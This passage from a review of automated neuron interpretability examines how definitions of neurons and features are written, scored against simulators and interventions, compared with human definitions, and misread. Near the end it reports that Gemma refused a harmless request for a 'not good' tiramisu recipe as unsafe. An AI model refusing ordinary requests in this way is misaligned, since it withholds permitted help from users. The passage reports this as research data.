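A neuron may respond reliably to years even if the network doesn't use it to work with years. Huang and colleagues therefore added an intervention test. They run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If this neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

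They ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, four concepts that together cover 27% of OpenAI's definitions. For locations, the model had to name a country's capital, and for verbs it had to change the tense. Because one neuron is unlikely to control such an answer, they swapped the activations of a growing share of a layer's neurons. They chose the neurons at random, by how well their definitions matched the concept, or by how closely their activations followed it.

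Choosing neurons by their activations worked much better than choosing them by their definitions, which was about as good as choosing at random. Only definitions about numbers did better than random, and they still did far worse than activations. These definitions would be little help in deciding which neurons to change to edit what the model knows about locations.

The intervention test is a little harsh on OpenAI's definitions, which described only what activates a neuron, because a definition can be right about a neuron's inputs and still fail. Bills and colleagues pointed out that a neuron that fires on full stops might help predict a capital letter or count sentences, and that their own definitions wouldn't distinguish the two.

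The test can also miss neurons that matter, because other neurons may carry the same information. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, but swapping a whole layer had an effect in every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, so it may make more sense to test definitions of causal roles on groups of neurons, as Arora's and Lindsey's teams did with their "Texas" groups.

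### Replacing neurons with their definitions

If a set of definitions were complete, it could replace the part of the network that computes the neurons' activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*.

The researchers first trained a transcoder, a wider substitute for part of the layer, with 32,768 units, only 32 of which are active on any token. A language model wrote a definition for each unit. Llama 3 8B then used each definition to predict, from 0 to 10, how active the unit would be on the last token of a text. They kept the 32 highest predictions, passed them through the transcoder's remaining weights, and ran the rest of Pythia as usual. For 10,000 texts, this took about 327 million predictions.

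With the transcoder's true activations, Pythia predicted the next word only about as well as an earlier version trained on a quarter of the data. With all the activations predicted from definitions, it did only as well as a version trained on 10 to 15% of the data. Setting the layer's output to zero had a similar effect, so the definitions preserved hardly more of the model's performance than assuming that no unit is ever active. A sparse autoencoder at the same layer gave similar results.

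Even this required using the true activations. Llama predicted high activations far too often, so the researchers adjusted each unit's predictions to match the distribution of its real activations. Without the adjustment, the model performed as if it had hardly been trained. Information about strength matters here because predictions that are all ten times too high don't lower a simulation score, but they do affect a network that has to run on them.

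Paulo and Belrose blame the result mainly on low specificity, which is the share of inactive units that the simulator correctly predicts to be inactive. Since 32,736 units are inactive on each token, even a small error rate produces many false alarms:

| Specificity | False alarms per token | False alarms per active unit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 205 |
| 99% | 327 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 33 | 1 |

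The real figure was about 80%. The false alarms compete with the units that should be active for the 32 places. Matching the distributions removes many false alarms, but it also removes many correct predictions. So a definition like "words related to food" is useless when thousands of others are equally vague, even if it sounds good for one unit. To be useful, it would have to rule out nearly all the texts about food on which the unit stays off.

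The simulator, Llama 3 8B, is a fairly small model, and a better one might make more accurate predictions from the same definitions. The adjustment also relied on only 10,000 predictions per unit. When the researchers matched the distribution on the test texts, the rewritten model did better than the model with the layer zeroed, and they expect that a larger sample would help too. But no such adjustment can add details that a definition leaves out.

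Tests that take little compute partly predicted these problems. Definitions that scored higher on detection, where a language model judges whether a unit fires anywhere in a passage, also had higher specificity and missed fewer active units.

### Testing the tests

With so many scores available, it helps to know which of them can recognise a bad definition. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, start with a neuron that fires on pets and six images, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

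| Definition | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, the definition "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" or "cat" scores as well as "pet" on precision. Showing people a neuron's top-activating images and asking whether the definition fits measures only recall.

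They turned this idea into two sanity checks. The missing labels test starts with a correct concept and removes half of its labels at random, which makes it too narrow. The extra labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. The researchers also repeated the tests on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. For real neurons in image and language models, some of the results were:

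| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half top-activating | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Of the 18 measures, only correlation, IoU, F1, cosine similarity and AUPRC (which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds) passed. Accuracy failed because most neurons fire rarely. If a neuron fires on 1 input in 10,000, doubling the number of positive labels adds only 1 error per 10,000 inputs, which hardly changes the accuracy.

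The simulation score's formula therefore passes, but the score fails when it is computed on the usual mixture of top-activating and random passages. In a further test, the researchers used neurons with known meanings, such as those in a network's final layer, and checked whether each measure ranked the correct definitions above the wrong ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, but dropped to 0.66 with the mixture. It seems clear that simulation scores should use a random sample, even though this requires far more text for neurons that fire rarely.

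Oikarinen and colleagues also find that tests on newly generated inputs favour definitions that are too narrow, because the inputs cover only what the definition names. This affects PRISM's scores from the previous section, since a description of one small part of what a neuron responds to could score as well as a description of all of it. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by also searching ordinary text for inputs that the definition missed.

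Passing both checks doesn't make a measure good in every respect. Correlation passes them and still ignores a tenfold error in strength.

### Good scores for a network that has learned nothing

Another check is to run the whole procedure on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote definitions for 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them by fuzzing.

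In the largest model, the definitions scored about as well for the random network as for the trained one, but in the smallest models they scored lower for the random networks. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random code every time it appeared, so that a repeated word never had the same code twice. The scores then fell to about the level of guessing.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because they turn the same word into similar activations each time, even though they have learned nothing. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that fires on, say, "stop", and the definition "the word 'stop'" would be correct. The high scores are also unlikely to come from shortcuts like those Chen found in fuzzing, because such shortcuts should have helped in the control too.

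So the definitions may well be true, but they describe the text more than anything the network has learned. In the random networks, each feature's activity was concentrated on one or a few tokens, while in the later layers of the trained networks it was spread over more tokens. The fuzzing score doesn't reflect this difference because it measures whether a definition fits, not whether the feature is interesting.

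Earlier results were more favourable to such scores. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that the scores separated trained from random networks with a single layer, which fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues saw in small models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that chess is very different from text, since any particular concept is rare in language, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) isn't necessarily rare. They claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones.

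## Do people or programs write the better definitions?

The tests from the previous section also work on definitions that people write, so researchers can compare people and programs. People did better in OpenAI's 2023 project. In most other comparisons, programs have matched or beaten people, but usually a language model was the judge and the programs got many more attempts per neuron.

### Scores from a simulator

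For the 2023 project, Bills and colleagues had contractors write definitions, and OpenAI reported that even GPT-4's definitions were worse than people's. The announcement doesn't give a score for people's definitions, but GPT-4's averaged only 0.151, and *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the project's data, describes both sets of scores as low. People's definitions therefore probably didn't predict the neurons well either.

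In 2024, Choi and colleagues ran a more careful comparison on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Four people wrote trial definitions, and the one with the highest scores, a member of the research team, then defined 100 random neurons. This expert saw the same passages as the program and could test drafts on the simulator. The expert wrote about three drafts per neuron, while the program wrote 25. The researchers chose each side's best draft using one set of passages and scored it on another, so that a high score on the first set due to chance wouldn't count in the comparison.

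The program's definitions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and the program did better on 75 of the 100 neurons. The simulator had been trained on similar definitions, which could have favoured the program's wording. With a simulator that had no such training, the program still led by 0.38 to 0.34 and did better on 65 neurons. So familiar wording can't explain the whole lead, but the extra drafts might.

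It's also unclear how much a lead of 0.06 matters to a reader. For one neuron, the program wrote "technical terms related to reinforcement learning" and gave a few examples. The expert wrote "terms related to reinforcement learning" and gave different examples. The program's definition scored 0.83 and the expert's 0.74, yet most readers would learn the same thing from both.

Atkinson and Feucht describe another case in which a program's definitions scored higher than people's. The program, SASC, defined units from BERT by having a language model summarise the phrases that most activated them. But the language model also generated the test texts from the definitions, and tests of this kind favour definitions that are too narrow.

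### The eight groups in ADAG

Arora and colleagues (2026) gave one expert and ADAG's explainers the same data on eight groups of neurons, which people had assembled in earlier work on the Dallas question. Simulators then scored their definitions of what activates each group and how it affects the output. The table lists the groups in order of the expert's lead over ADAG in input scores.

| Group | Inputs: expert | Inputs: program | Outputs: expert | Outputs: program |
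|---|---|---|---|---|
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

On inputs, the expert and the program each did better on four of the eight groups, and their means are almost equal, at 0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the program. This doesn't show that the two are equally good, because there are only eight groups and the differences for single groups range from 0.16 in the program's favour to 0.23 in the expert's. A rough 95% confidence interval for the average difference extends about 0.1 in either direction, so either could be better by about that much. The expert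 did better on all three "say" groups, which push the model towards an answer. People may be better at working out what activates such groups, although three cases are too few to tell.

On outputs, the program won seven groups and tied on one. If people and the program were equally good, either side would win all seven by chance about once in 64 such comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the program had several advantages.

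The program's most obvious advantage is that its entry was the best of 20 drafts. If the expert and the program write equally good drafts, with an average score of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 20 would score about 0.79 on average. The program would then appear to be 0.09 ahead of an expert who submitted a single draft.

ADAG also picked the winning draft using the same kind of score that the comparison reported. This may not matter much, because when Choi and colleagues rescored their winning drafts on new passages, the scores changed by only 0.04 on average.

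A bigger concern is that the program's definitions can contain the scores that the simulator is tested on. The explainer for outputs is given each possible next word's score, and the simulator then has to predict the same scores for the same prompts. In ADAG's full run on the capitals questions, one definition lists "Indianapolis" (−8), "Indiana" (−10) and "Kentucky" (−3) as words the group suppresses. A simulator can score well by copying these numbers, without inferring what the group does in general. An expert asked for a definition would be less likely to include them. If the winning definitions for the eight groups also contained such numbers, part of the program's 0.16 lead came from copying.

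The comparison supports only the claim that a language model can predict a group's output effects better from the program's definitions than from one expert's. It doesn't show that a person could do the same. It also used groups that people had assembled, which may be easier to define than the groups ADAG forms by itself.

### When people do the judging

Some studies had people make the predictions or judge the definitions. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* had 16 participants define two image features and then predict how strongly each would respond to new images. Gemma, a Google language model, did both tasks from written captions. Gemma scored 0.66 on a feature for branches and 0.88 on one for water, while the participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63.

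Most participants had correctly identified branches and water, though. Their scores were lower mainly because they found it hard to turn a definition into numbers. Seven of the 16 did better than Gemma at recognising images on which a feature was completely off, and these seven had written more detailed definitions than the rest. This is weak evidence because it covers only two features, but it suggests that the comparison measured skill at prediction more than skill at writing definitions.

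A comparison that Atkinson and Feucht describe avoids this problem by using artificial neurons whose correct definition is known. A program called MAIA and people each wrote definitions, using the same tools to run experiments, such as generating an image, editing it and checking how the neuron's activation changed. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's definitions to those from MILAN, the earlier captioning program, and marginally preferred them to the ones people wrote. This is the most direct evidence here that people can find a program's definitions as good as a person's. But many real neurons, unlike these artificial ones, may not have a correct definition.

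*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) didn't include any human definitions, but its results show how far simulation scores can differ from people's judgements. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same activations from GPT-2 XL in five formats. Five of the researchers then rated the definitions from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them. The table also shows simulation scores for neurons of the same kind.

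| Format | Tokens per prompt | GPT-3.5: simulation | GPT-3.5: rating | GPT-4: simulation | GPT-4: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation after every token (OpenAI's format) | 2,338 | 0.242 | 3.49 | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| Plain text plus a list of the most active tokens | 959 | 0.293 | 4.31 | 0.225 | 4.40 |
| Most active tokens in brackets | 886 | 0.260 | 4.05 | 0.224 | 4.27 |
| Brackets plus list | 1,032 | 0.283 | 4.20 | 0.217 | 4.35 |
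| Brackets plus list with activations | 1,360 | 0.279 | 3.84 | 0.222 | 4.31 |

For GPT-3.5, the simulator's scores and the raters' scores put the formats in nearly the same order, with the same best, second-best and worst. But in every row, GPT-3.5's definitions got the higher score from the simulator, while GPT-4's got the higher rating from people.

The simulator was another version of GPT-3.5, so it may have worked better with GPT-3.5's wording. The samples of neurons also weren't identical, and nobody rated the two models' definitions side by side. Even so, the disagreement is a good reason not to assume that human readers would prefer a program's definitions to an expert's because they have higher simulation scores. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI did check that people prefer higher-scoring definitions, but that may well be true on average and not for a particular pair of writers.

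The ratings of over 4 apply to neurons that are relatively easy to define, because Lee and colleagues had people rate only neurons for which OpenAI's definitions had scored above 0.35. The raters also judged each definition against a display of the neuron's activations, which makes it easier to notice when a definition misses something than when it is too broad.

### Cost and coverage

Programs cover far more neurons than people do. Choi and colleagues spent about $21,000, including the cost of scoring drafts, to describe all 458,752 neurons of the type they studied in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each neuron received two descriptions, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones, at about 2 cents per description.

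The expert needed 3.6 minutes per description. At that pace, writing one description for every neuron would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. If the expert earned $30 an hour, each description would cost $1.80, about 80 times as much as one written by the program.

Annotators with less expertise are much cheaper. Those who described image neurons for MILAN received 8 cents per description, only three or four times the program's cost, but they often disagreed with each other.

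Costs also depend heavily on the method. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 or $8,500, depending on the language model used, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Lee and colleagues shortened the prompt by more than half by listing the most active tokens instead of printing an activation after every token.

### Would a second run give the same definition?

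People often describe the same neuron differently, and so do programs. Choi and colleagues show five drafts that one explainer wrote for the same neuron. One, which scores 0.86, describes the neuron as responding to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". Others describe it as responding to mentions of stability or quality (0.08) or to terms from official documentation (0.01). A single run of this explainer would be quite likely to produce a useless definition.

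Small changes to the prompt can have a similar effect. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a neuron that GPT-4 described in terms of the letters "amy" with four of the five prompt formats. With the fifth, it wrote "adjectives related to texture", presumably because of words like "creamy". People rated the texture definition 2.6 and the others between 4.2 and 4.6.

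For another neuron, the five definitions ranged from "phrases that indicate an evaluation or judgement" (4.8) to conversational phrases and idioms (2.6). Three of the five were about success, performance or judgement, so the formats led to the same general area but different definitions.

Writing many drafts and keeping the one that scores best filters out most of the bad ones, but a second run may still pick a different draft, because several may score almost equally well. ADAG's short labels are unstable, and its summariser doesn't even compare drafts to filter out bad ones.

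### What people still decide

As with fixed lists of concepts, the decisions that people make when they set up an automatic pipeline affect every definition it writes.

| Decision | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Choi and colleagues used equal numbers of chat and web passages | The program can't describe a trigger that never appears |
| Cut-off | ADAG keeps neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of the combined score of the likeliest next tokens | Weaker neurons receive no definition |
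| Prompt | Lee and colleagues tried five formats | Average ratings for GPT-3.5 ranged from 3.49 to 4.31 |
| Number of groups | Arora and colleagues chose 64 for the capitals and 20 for a set of medical prompts | With 16 groups for the capitals, the silhouette score falls from 0.19 to 0.07 |
| Scoring rule | Most studies use the ordinary correlation | Another rule can change which result looks better |
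| What counts as good enough | OpenAI highlighted scores of at least 0.8 | Many definitions with such scores did poorly on stricter tests |

The scoring rule can change which simulator scores better, even when the definitions stay the same. Chen gave GPT-4's definitions of 400 neurons to a second simulator, Jev, and compared its predictions with GPT-4's own. By ordinary correlation, Jev did better on 256 neurons and averaged 0.197 against GPT-4's 0.160. By rank correlation, which uses only the order of the activations, GPT-4 was slightly ahead, at 0.083 against 0.074, though this difference could be due to chance.

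Researchers may also use the score to make the other decisions. Arora and colleagues tried several thresholds for marking tokens in the explainer's prompt and kept the one that led to the highest simulation scores. This is sensible, but any bias in the simulator then affects the explainer's prompt as well as which draft is chosen.

### Programs that draft and people who correct

An obvious compromise is to have a program write the first draft and a person correct it. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic sometimes named features this way, but they didn't measure whether it saved time or improved the names. None of the comparisons above tested this approach.

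A case from ADAG shows what correcting a label can add. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to recommend taking five pills at once. ADAG labelled one group of neurons "urgent medication reminders". Setting the group's activations to zero reduced the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 0%, and doubling them raised it to 52%. A reader who trusted the label might conclude that the group encodes dangerous ideas about medication.

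The researchers noticed, however, that the group is focused on the last token before the model's reply, and they think it makes the model follow instructions in general. That would explain the results equally well, since the prompt pressures the model to give quick advice about the pills. It would also lead to a very different prediction about what happens if someone removes the group from the model. (When they discuss the group in the text, the researchers call it "medical pronouns", which fits neither reading.)

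Choi and colleagues tested the reverse, with a person writing the drafts and a program scoring them. Their expert used the simulator's feedback to revise, but the study doesn't show how much this helped. Such feedback could also make definitions worse if the person starts writing for the simulator instead of the reader. On Neuronpedia, where users have competed with GPT to write the highest-scoring definition, one user complained about "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points". Another thought that the top definition had won by overgeneralising.

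Having people check every definition would cost far more than writing them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) budgets about $2.20 for three people to test one definition of a neuron on 180 inputs, and the resulting correlation still has an expected error of 20 to 25%. At that price, checking one definition for each neuron in Choi's database would cost about a million dollars, while checking one for each of ADAG's 64 groups would cost about $140. It therefore makes sense to have programs write all the definitions and have people check only those that someone plans to rely on.

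## In what ways can a definition be ambiguous or leave things unsaid?

People have to agree on what a definition means before they can check it. The definition "heavy borrowers with missed payments and a short history" names the three inputs with the largest average impacts on the bank's credit neuron. The neuron adds up impacts, so one large impact can make up for a missing one. Heavy credit use alone is enough for applicant B, and missed payments with a short history are enough for applicant C, who uses about as much credit as most people. But most readers would think the definition requires an applicant to meet all three conditions.

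"And" can also mean that one condition is enough, as in "discounts for students and pensioners". To see how much this matters, suppose the four inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the definition's words mean only above or below average. The neuron then fires for about 38% of applicants.

| Reading | Applicants who fit | Share of these for whom the neuron fires | Share of all firing cases covered |
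|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 12.5% | 99% | 32% |
| At least one condition | 87.5% | 44% | nearly 100% |

Almost all applicants who fit the first reading activate the neuron, but two thirds of those who activate it don't fit that reading. The second reading covers almost everyone who activates the neuron, but it also includes many applicants who don't. English has no short connective that means "add these up and see whether the total is large enough".

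Both people and language models write definitions that leave unclear how the listed items combine. One MILAN annotator wrote "chains, poles and animals", presumably meaning any of the three, but a reader could look for pictures that contain all of them. Formulas built from a fixed list of concepts avoid this ambiguity because AND and OR have exact meanings, but only formulas that are weighted sums can express that impacts add up.

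### How heavy is heavy?

The calculation above gave "heavy" the weakest possible meaning. By that standard, applicant C, with a U of only 0.2, is a heavy borrower, and few readers would agree. The next table keeps the first reading, with all three conditions, and changes only how far from average an applicant must be on each.

| Distance from average | Applicants who fit | Share of all firing cases covered |
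|---|---|---|
| Any | 12.5% | 32% |
| At least half a standard deviation | 2.9% | 8% |
| At least one standard deviation | 0.4% | 1% |

Two loan officers could therefore agree on every word of the definition and still disagree about most of the applicants it covers.

Choosing a threshold afterwards doesn't always make a vague phrase precise. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examined 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B on 168,964 tokens made up only of letters. For each letter, the researchers looked for the most specific neuron that fires on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. These neurons typically also fire on many tokens with the letter in second place, so the researchers summarise them as responding to "the letter near the start".

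"Near the start" could mean several things. The researchers tried "starts with the letter", "among the first two letters", "among the first three letters", "contains the letter", and a rule written by a language model. All five fit the neurons about equally poorly, with F1 scores between 0.55 and 0.65. The neuron for "b" also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", where the letter begins the second word inside the token, so "the start" may not always mean the start of the token.

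Vague words are common in automatic definitions too. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note that language models often write overly broad or generic summaries. A vague definition is also harder to prove wrong, whether a person or a program wrote it.

### Reading "Austin" or saying it

If a neuron's definition is "Austin", it could mean that the neuron fires when the text mentions Austin, or that the neuron makes the model more likely to write "Austin" next. It could also mean that the neuron suppresses the word. The first two meanings lead to opposite predictions for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The question doesn't mention Austin, so a neuron that detects the word should stay off, while a neuron that promotes it should be on.

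The researchers who grouped features by hand for this question distinguished the meanings by adding a verb, as in "capital" and "say a capital". Arora and colleagues also avoid the problem by using ADAG to get separate input and output descriptions, but a reader can't tell from a short label such as "Dallas Texas" whether it came from the input or the output description.

A definition based on only a unit's inputs or only its outputs can also hide what the unit does. *FADE* (2025), a study of why automatic descriptions fail, discusses a sparse autoencoder feature that influences the output of words related to "trouble". A description based on the words the feature promotes matched this concept well. The study also reports that, for some features, even people who inspect the activations on example texts don't fully capture the concept. People can also make the mistake of defining a neuron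 from its inputs alone, like the banker who summarises the credit neuron's inputs as "likely to default" without knowing how the neuron affects the output.

### The other 99% of the effect

Most definitions describe what a neuron does at its strongest and leave out the rest. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much this omits in ResNet-50, the standard image network. They set one neuron at a time to 0 and recorded how the network's predictions changed on each of 50,000 photographs:

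impact on an image = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

Loss measures how wrong the predicted probabilities are. The changes in accuracy and loss are the differences between the network with and without the neuron, each as a share of the network's total accuracy or loss over all the photographs. The researchers ranked the photographs by the neuron's activation and calculated how much of the total impact, ignoring signs, came from the top-ranked photographs.

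| Photographs with the highest activations | Share of all photographs | Share of impact, average neuron | First layer | Last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 3% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% | 55% | 85% |

Each of the top 15 photographs matters eight or nine times as much as an average one, but together they account for no more than a quarter of 1% of the impact. MILAN and its human annotators saw the same number of photographs, so this fault affects both manual and automatic work.

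These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. They add up changes regardless of sign, so thousands of tiny and possibly random changes make up a large share of the total, and a definition doesn't need to explain random changes. The top photographs would probably also account for a larger share of the impact in units that fire rarely, such as features in sparse autoencoders. Even so, a definition based on the top 1,000 photographs would leave out about 90% of the measured impact.

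A definition can omit part of a single meaning as well as a second, unrelated one. One neuron in ResNet-50 responds to birds at nearly all activation strengths, but the kind of bird varies with the strength. "Birds" would be a fair definition, while one based on the strongest activations might name only one kind.

Showing people more examples doesn't fully solve this. Oikarinen and Weng cite a finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that people can often understand a neuron's highest activations but quickly struggle when more of the activation range is included.

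### One neuron, several datasets

Even a careful description of a neuron's strongest activations depends on which texts or images the describer looked at. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT on several collections of sentences and read the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer.

| Source of the sentences | What the strongest examples have in common |
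|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone who had seen only the first collection could reasonably have defined the neuron as "questions about the meaning of songs". That definition would leave out the most important qualification, that it holds only for questions on Quora.

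To see whether this was common, the researchers annotated randomly chosen neurons. For each, they read ten top-activating sentences from one of four collections and looked for anything that at least three of them shared. Two people judged each set without knowing whether the sentences came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw.

| Ten sentences from | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
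|---|---|---|
| A neuron's top activations | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction's top activations | 82% | 18% |
| A random draw | 14% | 38% |

The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. Both annotators found a pattern in only 14% of the random draws, so the patterns for neurons are clearly not just chance. But random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons, so a clear pattern isn't evidence that a neuron is special.

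If we sort Italian towns by how far north they lie, the towns at the top of the list are in the Alps. If we sort Australian towns the same way, the top ones are in the tropics. Each list has an obvious pattern, but neither pattern is "north". Bolukbasi and colleagues report that something similar happens in BERT. The model represents sentences in a space where similar sentences lie close together, and the four collections occupy different regions of it. The extreme sentences in any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, and the resemblance a reader sees depends on the collection.

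Neurons in BERT may still have stable meanings. The researchers also counted how often common words appeared at five levels of activation. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as activation increased in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. But someone who reads only the top ten sentences could easily miss such a gradual trend.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests two reasons why the illusion may not affect its results. It studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which are more likely to behave the same way everywhere, and it takes its examples from the Pile, a large mixture of different kinds of text. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. The first reason is fairly convincing, but it doesn't apply to neurons without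 such a clear effect on the output.

Programs depend on the data as much as people do, because they usually start from the same top-activating examples. Among the human annotators, one found 0.56 patterns per set on average and another found 1.6, so the number of meanings also depended partly on who was reading. Experiments with different prompts showed that language models vary in a similar way.

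### What the author knows and the reader doesn't

Someone who writes "farming terms" after studying thirty examples knows roughly which terms they were, but the reader has only those two words. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* tested what happens when one takes such a definition literally.

The language model Claude Haiku 5.5 received 30 tokens on which a neuron fires and 30 on which it doesn't, and wrote a rule of at most 20 words. The two sets had similar token lengths, token frequencies and numbers of English words, so the rule couldn't succeed by describing these properties. In a separate query, the model received only the rule and picked the tokens that satisfied it. The researchers then searched for the smallest neuron that fires on at least 70% of the tokens a rule accepts, and checked whether it was the neuron the rule was written to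 describe.

Only 46% of the definitions written for neurons led to the intended neuron when followed, and the rest led to a different one.

The search can reject the right neuron when its rule is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 tokens, and the rule accepts those 100 and another 100. The neuron fires on only half of the accepted tokens, so it doesn't qualify, and the search moves on to a broader neuron. With this search, the rules for the letter neurons led back to the right neuron in 26% of cases, compared with 66% when the researchers instead looked for the neuron with the best F1 score. Because the results depend on the choice of search, the 46% is not a general error rate for definitions.

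The researchers also wrote rules for the overlap of two neurons, the tokens on which both fire. They studied 120 pairs that fire together much more often than chance, and found a rule that fitted the overlap well for 37 of them. For 24 of the 37, taking the rule literally led to a third, much larger neuron. A language model compared the meanings in 23 of these cases and judged 12 to be unrelated. The rule "farming terms", for example, led to a neuron for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

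Overlaps are a harsh test, because the search can return only single neurons and an overlap is almost never a neuron in its own right, but the results still show where the rules went wrong. On average, 73% of the tokens in an overlap satisfied its rule, while only 41% of the tokens that satisfied the rule were in the overlap. The rules described the examples fairly well but also accepted many other tokens, and nothing in their wording excluded those.

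The study is limited because it used single words and word fragments rather than full sentences, and because the researchers set the thresholds by hand. They also found that the language model generalised too readily from a few conspicuous tokens. A human author could make the same mistake, since someone who has seen the examples may not notice that the definition's wording also fits other things.

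Automatic methods often test a definition with a simulator, which may not understand it as a person would. Oikarinen and Weng warn that an explainer could use a code that people can't interpret and still score well if the simulator shares that code. They recommend using different models as explainer and simulator, but models that learned from similar text may still share a misunderstanding.

### Is there always a word for it?

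A definition may also be misleading because its author had no better word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts, so understanding AI requires new words. They mention the program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised the best human players. The program may have recognised a pattern on the board that had no name because nobody had thought of it.

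Hewitt and colleagues also argue that familiar words encourage confirmation bias. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit whose activation corresponded fairly well to whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Readers will assume that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call it "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably responds to something different. The subscript is a useful warning, but it doesn't specify the difference.

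Two definitions can each be reasonable and still mislead readers about how the neurons are related. If one neuron is defined as "weekdays" and another as "time", readers would expect the second to fire on nearly everything that activates the first, because weekdays are a kind of time expression. *A Geometric View* compared the neurons for word lists such as weekdays and months with the neurons for the broader groups that contain these lists. In 60% of the comparisons, neither neuron's tokens mostly fell within the other's, compared with 13% when random words from the same groups replaced the lists.

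Hewitt and colleagues largely concede the objection that existing words are enough if one uses more of them. They agree that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but say that the description could be long and cumbersome, like having to explain what a house is every time instead of saying "house". Their case is then mainly about convenience, a weaker claim than their title suggests. Convenience does matter for most definitions of neurons, because they have to fit into a few words.

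Another objection is that machine concepts will become more like human ones as models improve, since models already share far more of our concepts than they once did. Hewitt and colleagues reply that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still drastically alter a model's answer, for reasons nobody can explain. They also expect systems that surpass people to develop more concepts that people lack. That seems plausible, but people can learn such concepts. In Hewitt and colleagues' best example, Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

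Hewitt and colleagues also tried to create such a word. They had Gemma rate its own answers, then trained a new word to stand for whatever distinguished the highest-rated answers from the lowest-rated ones, without changing anything else in the model. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense. When asked for an extremely "not good" one, it refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. No one would have expected this from the ordinary meaning of "good". But the difference is easy to describe in plain English once someone has seen the answers, which supports the first objection.

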